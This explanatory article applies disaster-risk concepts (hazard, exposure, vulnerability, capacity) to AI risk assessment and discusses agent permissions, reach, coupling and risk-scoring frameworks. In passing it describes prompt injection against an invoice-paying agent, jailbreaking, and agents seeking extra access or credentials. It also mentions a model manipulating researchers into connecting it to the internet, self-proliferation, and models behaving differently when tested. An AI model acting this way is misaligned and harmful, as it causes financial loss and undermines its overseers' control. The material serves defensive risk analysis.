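# Measuring deployment exposure alongside model propensity in AI risk assessment

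## Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and the evaluation of AI models

AI risk assessment estimates what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. For general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents, much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests that researchers run on a model, often before its public release. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, and others measure how it tends to behave. Deployment exposure is a separate quantity that covers the people, assets and systems a model can affect once deployed, and the access through which it can affect them. Two companies can run the same model and create very different amounts of exposure.

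People who study floods, earthquakes and industrial accidents have settled terms for distinguishing a hazard, such as a flood, from what is exposed to it, such as the town in its path, and they measure both. AI evaluators mostly use other terms, chiefly capability and propensity, which describe the model. Whether AI risk assessment should also measure exposure depends on how the two sets of terms relate.

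### How disaster analysts divide up risk

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) publishes definitions that a UN intergovernmental expert group agreed on in 2016. They define a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Examples include floods, earthquakes, dam failures and factory explosions. Analysts describe a hazard by its location, intensity, frequency and probability, and they can do this whether or not anyone lives nearby.

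UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), an entry in the agency's online glossary, defines exposure as the situation of people, housing, infrastructure and other "tangible human assets located in hazard-prone areas". It can be measured simply by counting residents or buildings. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or assets more susceptible to a hazard's impacts. Capacity is the strengths and resources, from hospitals to competent local leadership, that a community has for managing and reducing risk. The UN group defined disaster risk as potential loss over a given period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity".

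To see how hazard, exposure and vulnerability combine, suppose a river has a 1% chance each year of flooding the surrounding plain with a metre of water. If the plain is empty, the flood damages no property. If the plain holds a town of 1,000 houses, the flood might do $60,000 of damage to each house. If the residents raise their living floors above the water line, the same flood damages only yards and foundations, at $5,000 a house.

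| The same flood, with a 1% chance each year | Houses on the plain | Damage per house | Loss if the flood comes | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty plain | 0 | none | $0 | $0 |
| Town | 1,000 | $60,000 | $60 million | $600,000 |
| Town with raised houses | 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 million | $50,000 |

The hazard is identical in every row, so measuring only the river would not distinguish these places. Exposure is higher in the town than on the empty plain. The raised houses are less vulnerable than the ordinary ones but equally exposed, because they still stand on the flood plain. If the town then builds another 1,000 raised houses, its average loss doubles to $100,000 a year, even though the hazard is unchanged. A warning system that gives residents a day to move their cars and furniture uphill would be an example of capacity.

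Multiplying the columns is a simplification. The UN defines risk only as "a function" of the four elements, without specifying its form. The elements can affect each other. A thousand houses flooded on the same night may cost more than a thousand times as much as one, because the builders and the hospital are flooded too. One cause can also change several elements at once. According to PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, an explainer from UNDRR's information service, climate change can alter the frequency and intensity of hazardous events, people's vulnerability to them and the pattern of exposure. The UN terminology also includes indirect economic losses, such as those from interrupted supply chains, which can affect people far outside the flooded area and long after the water has gone.

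The division matters in practice because each element offers a different way to intervene. A city can limit exposure by forbidding new building on the plain or relocating people who already live there, and it can reduce vulnerability by reinforcing the buildings. These are the main options for many natural hazards, such as earthquakes, because people cannot prevent the hazard itself. AI developers can change the hazard by retraining the model, which is one good reason for them to study the model closely.

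### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

Engineers who work on nuclear plants and other complex machinery often start from a different definition. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis is an answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer forms a triplet, made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk *R* is the whole set of triplets:

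R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Their definition also separates risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, and risk includes the likelihood that the source turns into damage. The ocean, for example, is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on a liner. They expressed this as a symbolic equation, risk = hazard / safeguards, and counted simple awareness among the safeguards, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is safer than one who does not.

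Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as probability *times* consequence, preferring "probability *and* consequence". The river example shows why. Suppose the town of ordinary houses faces three possible floods, at most one of which happens in a year: a small one with a 10% chance and $2 million of damage, the 1% flood with $60 million, and an extreme one with a 0.1% chance and $200 million. The small and extreme floods each contribute $200,000 to the average annual loss, so multiplying probability by consequence makes them equally bad. Yet the town would recover from the small flood within weeks and might never recover from the extreme one.

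To distinguish such cases, Kaplan and Garrick ordered the scenarios by damage and added up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The town has a 0.1% chance each year of losing at least $200 million, a 1.1% chance of losing at least $60 million and an 11.1% chance of losing at least $2 million. Plotting these points gives a "risk curve". Kaplan and Garrick held that the curve itself is the risk and that its average is only one fact about it. They added that a full statement of risk requires a family of curves, because the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies.

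Kaplan and Garrick also responded to critics of a well-known study of reactor accidents, who had objected that any list of scenarios is finite and that the danger lies in the ones nobody thought of. They proposed adding a category called "other" to the list and asking what probability to assign it given the evidence, including the evidence that nothing of the kind has happened yet. This is possible because they used "probability" for a degree of confidence and "frequency" for the results of repeated trials, so an analyst can assign a probability to an event that has never occurred. This is useful for a technology with a short record of accidents, though the resulting probability is only as reliable as the analyst's judgement.

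With the UN terms, an analyst can see that a flood costs $60 million because 1,000 houses stand in the water and each is easy to damage. A triplet combines these causes in the single quantity *x*, so a reader who sees only *x* cannot tell whether to move the houses or raise them. However, the triplets show rare catastrophes alongside frequent nuisances and require the analyst to describe how the damage comes about. An analyst can combine the two definitions by listing the scenarios first and then working out each consequence from exposure, vulnerability and capacity.

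### What a model can do, what it tends to do and what it has to work with

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. Being able to add two eight-digit numbers correctly is a capability. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, had a propensity to politely refuse requests for harmful content, although users who found ways around its training (a practice called jailbreaking) showed that it could produce the content.

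Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, offer a more exact account. They treat both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, properties that consist in what *would* happen under certain conditions. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. To measure fragility, one holds the glass fixed, varies the force and records when it breaks. In the same way an evaluator holds the AI system fixed, varies its circumstances and estimates

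p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour *v*, given features of the context *π* and properties of the system *θ*. For a capability, the features to vary are the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum. For a propensity they are incentives and cues: whether the request presents a harmful act as justified, for instance, or whether there are signs that someone is watching. A propensity, on this account, is a relationship between behaviour and circumstances, so a single percentage from a single test says little about it unless the circumstances come with it.

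Propensities also differ from capabilities in that more is not always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5). A very cautious system takes the sure $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so both do worse on average than a system with a moderate attitude to risk. Romero and colleagues apply this idea in tests of 28 propensities, including risk aversion, cooperativeness and the habit of answering without the necessary information. Each test item has a range of propensity levels, on a scale from −3 to +3, within which a system should respond well. They also report that adding measured propensities to a statistical predictor based on capabilities improved predictions on question sets where half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text,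 so that a tendency to answer anyway matters as much as reading skill. The gain appeared only on certain kinds of task, which suggests that evaluators need to know the task before deciding which propensities to measure.

Affordances are the tools, permissions, resources and freedom from oversight that a deployed model has for acting on the world. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a proposal from the evaluation group Apollo Research. Absolute capabilities are a system's underlying skills, such as the skill to browse the web. Contextual capabilities are what the system can do in its present situation, so a system with that skill but no internet connection lacks the contextual capability to browse. Reachable capabilities are what the system could do after using its present affordances to obtain more.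 For example, a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can still get the sum right if it has a browser and finds an online calculator.

In this terminology, a model's capabilities and affordances can change separately. An operator can connect a model to the internet or to a company's payment system in an afternoon, without retraining it. The model's absolute capabilities stay the same, but it can bring about more things. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommended that auditors examine any proposal to expand a system's affordances much as they would examine a new model. They also counted the number of people a system interacts with among its affordances. Giving that number its own name, reach, is clearer because a model can gain a million users without gaining any new tools.

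### Why evaluation centres on the model

AI researchers have long compared systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Voudouris and colleagues attribute the dominance of benchmarks to convenience and competition, since they are cheap to run, yield one number that looks comparable across systems, and come with ready-made leaderboards. For harmful tendencies, the usual method is red-teaming, in which testers write prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues doubt that either method measures a disposition properly, because a benchmark gives an average over one collection of questions and red-teaming gives the worst behaviour that testers happened to find. A more important limitation for assessing exposure is that both methods test the AI system without the people it might affect.

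*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) is an influential statement of this approach for severe risks, written by 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and non-profit organisations. It covers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and proposes two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model *could* cause such harm. The paper lists nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running). Alignment evaluations test whether the model has the propensity to use its capabilities harmfully. ARC Evals, a small testing group, had already examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

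Many governance proposals of the time, including the draft EU AI Act with its list of high-risk applications, sorted AI systems by where people used them. Shevlane and colleagues argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a seemingly harmless setting. They wrote that society needs tools for assessing both the setting and the model, and that their paper would deal with the model. As a cautious rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. They thought even a restricted, small-scale deployment might be too dangerous if the model was capable enough and badly aligned.

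Shevlane and colleagues did consider exposure. They described deployment as "a large increase in the model's exposure to the external world", and recommended that developers widen it in steps as evidence of safety accumulates. Their list of the limitations of model evaluation began with factors beyond the AI system. For example, a model might later use other models as tools, or society might prove less resilient than expected. They excluded structural risks, which depend especially on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. They explained in detail how to measure the model, but did not offer a comparable method for measuring what it would be exposed to.

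Model evaluation advanced before the measurement of deployment for practical reasons. Before release, a developer can test the model but has no users to count. A model's score also applies to every later product that uses the model, while a description of one deployment may be out of date within a month. These reasons explain why model evaluation came first better than they justify stopping there. By December 2025, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that public attempts to estimate AI risk were still largely limited to measuring capabilities. They applied Kaplan and Garrick's triplet to AI and concluded that a capability score is an input to a risk model. The output should be in units of likelihood and harm, which requires further facts, such as who might attack, what the target is and how the harm would occur.

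The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for a related problem, which is that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. In one study it cites, language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The report concludes that understanding a system's risk in practice requires examining real deployments, including how different users interact with the system and what consequences follow.

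Better tests could narrow that gap by predicting more accurately how a model behaves, including how its propensities shift with the setting in which people use it. But even an evaluator who knew exactly how often a model would take a harmful action in any given situation would be like the hydrologist who knows everything about the river. The evaluator still wouldn't know whether the model can send payments or only draft them, how many people act on its advice, whether those people could absorb a loss, or what else stops working when the model fails. What does a model's score leave unknown about the harm its deployment may cause, and how much of that can anyone measure?

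## What counts as exposure when the hazard is an AI system

The UN definition of exposure depends on being in a hazard-prone area, such as a flood plain. AI systems have no equivalent area. A model running on computers in Iowa can draft a legal letter in Manila, screen job applicants in Leeds and adjust the heating of an office in Oslo. To measure its exposure, an analyst first has to decide what to use instead of a hazard-prone area. The researchers who applied the disaster terms to AI disagree about this and about what the hazard is.

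### The risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, took an equation from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and common a source of harm is, while "exposure" and "vulnerability" mean much the same as in the UN's terminology. The owner of a chemical plant, for example, can reduce the risk from leaks by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building the plant far from towns (exposure) or giving the workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

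Hendrycks and Mazeika called the equation "notional" and wrote that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". The equation means only that the benefit of changing one factor depends on the other two, and it isn't meant for calculating a risk. For example, protective clothing reduces risk much more beside a tank of chlorine than beside a tank of water.

Multiplying hazard by exposure can count an AI system's users twice. A river floods equally often whether ten houses or ten thousand stand beside it, but a chatbot gives more harmful answers when more people use it. If an analyst measures the hazard as the chatbot's harmful answers per year, that total already reflects the number of users, and multiplying it by the number of users counts them again. Measuring the hazard as a rate per conversation avoids this.

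Hendrycks and Mazeika also proposed dividing the product by "ability to cope", which resembles what the UN calls capacity. They reasoned that people who lost control of a powerful AI might have no ability to cope, which would make the risk limitless. Including ability to cope makes sense because recovery matters, but dividing by zero makes a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance equally limitless, so an analyst couldn't use the result to decide which to work on.

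### Is the hazard the model, its behaviour or an event?

Applying the equation to AI requires deciding what corresponds to the chemicals. One option is the model. Touzet and colleagues describe a model's capabilities as sources of risk and proxies for hazard. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, locate the hazard in the model's flaws and in how people build and supervise it, including its opacity, biased data and coding mistakes. By contrast, Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026), in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, define a hazard as an event that may cause loss. In their hiring tool example, the hazard is the rejection of a candidate. The scoring model and the candidate both take part in that event, and poor training of the model contributes to it.

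If the hazard is the model, it's hard to say how frequent the hazard is, because a model is a thing rather than an event. An event, such as a tool rejecting a candidate, does have a frequency, but defining the hazard this way includes the victim in it. An analyst can then no longer hold the hazard fixed while changing the number of people it affects. The main attraction of the disaster terms was that they kept the two separate.

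Treating harmful *behaviour* as the hazard, such as sending a dangerous command or giving dangerous advice, avoids both problems. An evaluator can observe how often a behaviour occurs under given conditions, in a test where nobody gets hurt. It is the closest equivalent to the metre of water on the plain. However, some harms involve no single harmful act. If every bank in a country used the same credit model, each refusal might be defensible, yet some people would be unable to borrow anywhere. Fumagalli and colleagues' definition handles such cases better.

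The choice also affects how analysts classify real systems. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) argue that separating hazard, exposure and vulnerability helps to identify where an AI system's risk comes from and how to reduce it. In a companion chapter, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024), they cite traffic-management AI as an example of high hazard, "regardless of the levels of exposure and vulnerability", because a failure can directly cause fatal accidents. But the failure is dangerous because the system controls signals that drivers obey. The same error would harm nobody if engineers ran the software on recorded traffic. So what they call hazard here already includes the system's connection to the road.

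### Who or what is exposed

Zanotti and colleagues use "exposure" much as the UN does. Their main example is the recommender systems that choose what people see on very large online platforms, which EU law defines as platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. One bad recommendation does little damage, but the number of people affected can still make the system high-risk. Schiaffonati, Chiffi and Zanotti (2026), in a lecture also titled *AI-Related Risk*, call these "exposure-critical systems" and add that deepfakes can be very risky for the same reason. They point out that the draft EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems left out recommender systems until amendments in June 2023, which makes sense only if one considers hazard alone.

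Novelli and colleagues have a broader account, adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. They define exposure as an inventory of the elements within range of the hazard, including intangible ones such as rights and values. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The exposed elements are legal principles, including equality, transparency and the right to a defence. Vulnerability covers attributes such as ethnicity, income and education that make some defendants more susceptible to harm.

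Including rights captures harms that a count of injuries or dollars would miss. But a list of rights doesn't change with the scale of use, so it is the same for a court that runs the software on 50 defendants a year as for one that runs it on 50,000. An analyst can fix this by counting the people whose rights are at stake as the exposed element and using the rights to describe what those people could lose.

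The model's fourth factor, response, covers existing measures that counteract the risk, such as data protection law or rules on data quality. Novelli and colleagues use it to separate intrinsic risk from net risk, the risk that remains after those measures. The distinction is useful for AI agents. If a human must approve every action an agent takes, an assessor should report the risk with and without this approval, because tired approvers may approve everything.

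Some definitions reverse the roles and treat the AI system as the thing at risk. Ferrigno and colleagues themselves later describe the exposed asset as "the AI system and its applications". Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, define exposure as the people, property and systems in zones that AI-related hazards affect, but vulnerability as an internal weakness of the AI system. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) defines vulnerability in a similar way. This makes sense in computer security, where the system needs protecting, but it means that "low vulnerability" could describe a model that resists hackers or a user who can afford to lose $1,000. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes similar confusion among "hazard", "risk" and "threat", and MIT's *Delphi findings*,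 a web page on an expert survey, uses "exposed" and "vulnerable" almost interchangeably.

Xia and colleagues examined 16 AI risk assessment frameworks published by governments, companies and non-profits. They judged that 15 touched on exposure, but they had to infer this from the questions in each framework because none specified which risk factors it covered. Most of the frameworks relied on questionnaires, so a framework could "cover" exposure with a question about who might be affected, without requiring anyone to count those people.

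Labour economists also use "exposure" to mean the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. A translator may have high exposure in this sense even if nobody at her agency uses AI. A retired man has none, but he is exposed to an AI hazard if a model decides whether he receives housing benefit. The economists' measure may help to predict where people will adopt AI, but it doesn't show who an AI system can harm today.

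### Do tools belong to the hazard or to exposure?

Hendrycks and Mazeika treat access as exposure in one of their examples. To reduce the risk of a contractor leaking data, a company can choose more trustworthy contractors (hazard), give them access to fewer of the rooms that hold sensitive data (exposure), or encrypt the data (vulnerability). If an AI agent replaces the contractor, the company can reduce exposure by limiting the agent's permissions.

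Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, traces the sequences of events that lead to accidents and estimates their likelihood and severity. In the AI version, each sequence runs from a "source aspect" of the system to an "impact domain", such as people's health or a society's infrastructure. The source aspects are capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances. The paper defines affordances as the "inputs, configurations, and surroundings" that let a system function and interact with its environment. Unrestricted internet access therefore belongs at the start of the sequence, with reasoning ability and knowledge of biochemistry, while the people harmed are at the end.

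| | What the hazard is | What is exposed | Where access to tools goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | A source of danger, such as a power-seeking tendency | People, property and systems | With exposure, in the contractor example |
| Zanotti and colleagues | A source of harm, such as a malfunction | People and assets that could suffer harm | With the hazard, in the traffic example |
| Novelli and colleagues | Flaws in the model, its data or its supervision | Goods, the environment, rights and values | With the hazard, as "interaction with other devices" |
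| Wisakanto and colleagues | Anything from a bypassed security control to an infiltrated power grid | Individuals, society and the biosphere | With capabilities, as a source of risk |

The case for grouping tools with the hazard is that they can make a system more capable. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system with advanced reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a network, which together could enable sophisticated attack planning that no two of them would. An evaluator who tested the model without network access would underestimate what the system can do.

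The disagreement arises because tools can both improve a model's abilities and let it act on the world. A calculator helps a model get sums right, and a link to a bank account lets it move money. A web browser does both, since the model can look up facts and also submit forms. One way to separate these functions is to replace a real tool with a convincing simulation. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a fake control panel for a factory, and the agent behaves exactly as it would with the real one. Any effect the panel has on the agent's skill or conduct appears in the test, so it belongs to the hazard. The only remaining difference is that the real panel moves machinery, and that difference is exposure.

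Capability and propensity tests should therefore include the tools a model will have, and the assessor should separately record what those tools connect to. The separation isn't perfect, since a model that detects that a test is simulated may behave differently. But it lets the assessor account for both roles the tools play without counting either twice.

### Three test cases

If exposure means the number of customers, a capable model with no customers has zero exposure, and a literal reading of the equation gives zero risk. That would be reasonable for a model stored on a disconnected drive, unless someone stole it. But a model with no customers may still have access to its developer's code, because the staff use it for programming. Novelli and colleagues' inventory of everything within range would include that code.

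Even the stored model could have millions of users a day after its release, whereas a flood plain fills with houses much more slowly. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb is to judge a model by its capabilities and assume misuse or misalignment. That rule is most persuasive here, because today's exposure is such a poor guide to next week's. In Wisakanto and colleagues' bottleneck analysis, the assessor looks ahead by raising one property of the system to its highest plausible level, holding the others fixed and asking what harm becomes possible. For a model awaiting release, the assessor should raise access.

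*A weak chatbot with a billion users.* Suppose each user has one conversation a day, and one conversation in ten million produces an answer that seriously harms the user. That rate would be hard to detect in testing, but it would harm 100 people a day, or 36,500 a year. With 10,000 users, the same chatbot would harm one person every 1,000 days. Zanotti and colleagues' account explains this case well, because the hazard is equal in both deployments and only the exposure differs. (The arithmetic assumes the same error rate for everyone, although rates can vary with the setting of use.)

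Suppose a single agent has write access to a power grid's controls, meaning that it can change settings as well as read them. A million people may depend on the grid, but the agent's only user is the grid operator, so a count of users would put its exposure close to zero. If the agent sends 50 commands a day and, like the chatbot, makes one serious error in ten million, and each such error blacks out the whole grid, it would cause a blackout about once in 550 years. That averages 1,825 people a year, far fewer than the chatbot harms, but all million would lose power on the same day. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to averages applies here, since a hospital can treat a few extra patients every day more easily than it can manage a city without electricity.

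The grid agent is also the case where the definitions conflict most. Under Zanotti and colleagues' reasoning about traffic, it would be a high-hazard system, and Wisakanto and colleagues would record its access as a source of risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika would treat the access as exposure, by analogy with the contractor. All of them would identify the agent as dangerous, but an assessor who used one definition for the hazard and another for exposure could count the access twice or leave it out.

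### Two differences from floods

First, people choose an AI system's exposure and can change it quickly. A developer decides who can use a model, and an operator decides what it can access. Zanotti and colleagues note that people can also withdraw a dangerous technology from the market. With floods, people decide where to build but not where the river can reach. The person exposed to an AI system is also often not the one who made the choice. A family that buys a house by a river chooses the location and can see the river, but a defendant doesn't choose whether the court uses prediction software and may not know that it does.

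People choose the exposure, so it can depend on how they measure the hazard. A developer that gets good test results may release a model to more people and give it more permissions. If the tests missed something, the error then affects far more people than it would have after worrying results. Floods are a partial parallel, since a new levee can encourage people to build behind it. With AI, though, exposure routinely depends on the measured hazard, because developers test a model to decide how widely to release it.

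Second, an AI system may increase its own exposure by seeking more access, which a natural hazard such as a river can't do. An agent with a browser and an email address can open accounts, ask its user for more permissions or find a password that someone left in a file. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain that a system might do this without desiring power for its own sake, because extra access helps with almost any goal. Wisakanto and colleagues make a related point about engineering methods. An analyst can estimate a power line's risk of failure from the known failure rates of its components, but an AI system can discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody had listed.

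Exposure in the equation therefore depends partly on the hazard. Two agents with identical permissions can have different exposure after a month if one tends to stay within its task and the other tends to collect credentials. An assessor needs to know both which permissions the operator granted and what the agent could obtain by using them, which Sharkey and colleagues address with the idea of reachable capabilities.

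### Affordances, reach and coupling

A single number can't describe exposure in all three cases, which suggests dividing it into affordances, reach and coupling. The chatbot has enormous reach and few affordances, while the grid agent has many affordances and little reach. Coupling, which is how tightly other systems depend on a model's outputs, explains why one bad command from the grid agent could affect a million people who don't use it.

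| | Affordances | Reach | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model, used only by its developer's staff | Access to the company's code | Small, until release | Depends on which products use the code |
| Weak chatbot | Can only send text to its users | A billion people | Loose, if people check before acting on its answers |
| Grid agent | Can change the grid's settings | One operator | Tight, since a failure spreads within seconds |

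The parts of exposure also require different evidence and remedies. An operator can list an agent's permissions and revoke some of them, and a developer can count its users and limit sign-ups. But they might not know which other systems depend on the model, so measuring coupling means asking the organisations that run those systems. A grid company could reduce coupling without changing the agent's access by installing equipment that rejects any command that would overload a line.

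Each part has precedents. Hendrycks and Mazeika list two relevant principles of safe design, though they don't connect them to their equation. "Least privilege" means giving an agent only the permissions it needs, which limits affordances, and "loose coupling" makes a rapid cascade of failures less likely. For reach, the European Commission's research centre has proposed using a general-purpose model's number of users as an indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Some schemes for scoring AI agents already grade the agents' access and autonomy.

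The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. If a million people each let an assistant read and send their email, the danger comes from affordances and reach together, and an assessor who looked at each separately would miss it. Vulnerability is a separate factor. A hospital with a backup generator depends on the same grid as its neighbours, so it is equally exposed, but like the raised houses on the flood plain, it suffers less if the grid fails.

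Zanotti and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether anyone can estimate exposure for general-purpose AI at all. People keep finding new uses for these systems, so it is hard to predict whom a failure would affect. The doubt is strongest for coupling, which can grow without anyone deciding to increase it, and for the range of tasks within reach. It is weaker for the number of users, which a company can count when it runs the model on its own servers. It is weakest for affordances, because someone has to grant an agent its first permissions and can record them.

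## The tools, permissions and autonomy a deployed model has

An agent's permissions can change soon after someone first grants them. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default can read files in the folder where the user starts it but must ask before it changes code or systems. Users can then give it standing permission for routine tasks. Two people who installed the same agent on the same day may therefore have given it quite different access a month later.

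Even an up-to-date list of permissions doesn't show how dangerous they are. One agent might have 40 tools that only read company dashboards, while another has a single tool that sends wire transfers. A person might approve every action or only glance at a log once a day. In 2026 several groups published methods for turning such facts into a score so that a company could compare its agents. Judging those scores requires understanding how access leads to harm.

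### How a tendency becomes an effect

In a framework published in November 2023, Sharkey and colleagues trace an AI system's effects on the world back through their causes. The effects come from the system's behaviours, meaning what it does and in what context. Those behaviours depend on the system's capabilities, its propensities and the affordances available to it. Further back are the algorithms the model has learned, the data and computing power used to train it, and the decisions of the people who train, secure, deploy and govern it. An auditor can look for problems at any of these points.

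Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices that arrive by email. The agent can fill in a payment form, and it has a propensity to obey 2% of the instructions that attackers hide in emails, an attack called prompt injection. If attackers send 100 such emails a month, the agent will obey about two. The harm depends on the agent's permissions, even though its capability and propensity stay the same. With read-only access, it might write two misleading summaries. If it can draft payments, a clerk could notice the two strange drafts. If it can send up to $10,000 at a time without approval, the company could lose up to $20,000 a month.

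Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, makes the same argument about misalignment: the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and its tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions. Real agents have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which was possible only because they had tools for irreversible actions. Stein also points out that browsing the open web makes an agent more likely to encounter prompt injections, and that an email or payment tool lets it carry out the malicious instructions. The invoice company could therefore reduce its risk by limiting whose emails the agent reads or by removing the payment tool.

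Sharkey and colleagues list four factors that determine a system's affordances:

- **Distribution** is how many people use the system and how far other systems incorporate it.
- **Actuators, interfaces and scaffolding** include robot arms, web browsers and code interpreters. Scaffolding is software that feeds a model's outputs back into the same model or into others, so that it can work through a task in many steps.
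- **Online training** means training a model on data from its own interactions. If it interacts with real people, it can affect them before its official release.
- **Guardrails** limit the other affordances, for example by requiring an agent to ask a person before it goes online, spends money or starts new copies of itself.

Guardrails can fail, so an assessor shouldn't treat a blocked action as an impossible one. Sharkey and colleagues cite a filter that had only "qualified success" in stopping the image generator Stable Diffusion from producing sexually explicit pictures.

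They also consider how capabilities could change affordances. A highly capable system whose only access to the outside world is a terminal for talking to researchers might manipulate them into connecting it to the internet. Very capable models are also more attractive to thieves, who could run them without the developer's restrictions. A record of granted permissions is therefore least informative for the most capable systems, which may eventually gain much more access than anyone approved.

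### Auditing changes in access

Sharkey and colleagues recommended audits for changes in a system's affordances, including a new plugin, a loosened guardrail and each stage of a wider release. These audits would include a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. The amount of auditing would rise with the system's absolute capabilities and its affordances, so a weak model with extensive access could need as much scrutiny as a strong model with little access.

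The proposal's main advantage is timing, because developers usually evaluate a model before release, but the invoice agent becomes dangerous when somebody connects it to the bank, which may be months later. The main difficulty is the number of changes to examine. If a company has 500 agents and each gains one permission a month, its auditors would have to examine 6,000 changes a year. Sharkey and colleagues were writing about extreme risks from the most advanced systems, and they deliberately put safety ahead of cost. Applying their idea to ordinary agents would require a quick way to find the changes that deserve an audit.

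*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) offers a partial solution. Software companies often keep a "bill of materials" that lists a program's components, and AgentRiskBOM is a similar file for an agent's authority. It records the agent's tools, memory, approval rules and logging, and what its passwords and keys let it access. Comparing two versions of the file shows what has changed. Dutta and Moharir tested this with 33 changes, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging, and their program identified all of them. Since they made the changes in the same files that the program reads, the test shows that the comparison works when the records are accurate. The program would miss the change if an employee widened the agent's access by pasting a password into a chat and didn't update the file.

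### Two ways to score an agent

AgentRiskBOM also includes a risk score out of 100 with six inputs: the agent's autonomy, the risk tier of its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its external exposure, how long its memory lasts, and "governance weakness". Governance weakness rises if, for instance, the agent has no emergency stop or can use high-risk tools without approval.

Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents, including coding agents, tools that answer questions from documents, and systems in which several agents work together. The mean score was 53.5. Seven of the 13 fell into what they call the high-risk quadrant, meaning they were rated at least A3 for autonomy and at least T4 for their most dangerous tool. Only AutoGPT, with 71 points, scored high enough overall to be labelled "High". The other six received milder labels, so a company that looked only at the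 label would miss that they also combine considerable autonomy with dangerous tools.

The labels also depend on the formula. When Dutta and Moharir rescored the agents with a different formula, the two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean an identical order), but only 46% of the agents kept the same label. Dutta and Moharir therefore recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first, not to certify that an agent is safe.

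Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, wanted to stop low scores from hiding a high one. ARC rates an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions:

| What the dimensions describe | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| The agent's authority | Autonomy, decision scope, action authority, system reach, control over other agents |
| How far errors spread and how long they last | Temporal coupling (whether actions trigger further actions), blast radius, persistence of memory, reversibility |
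| Data | Sensitivity, risk from combining data, routes by which data can leave |

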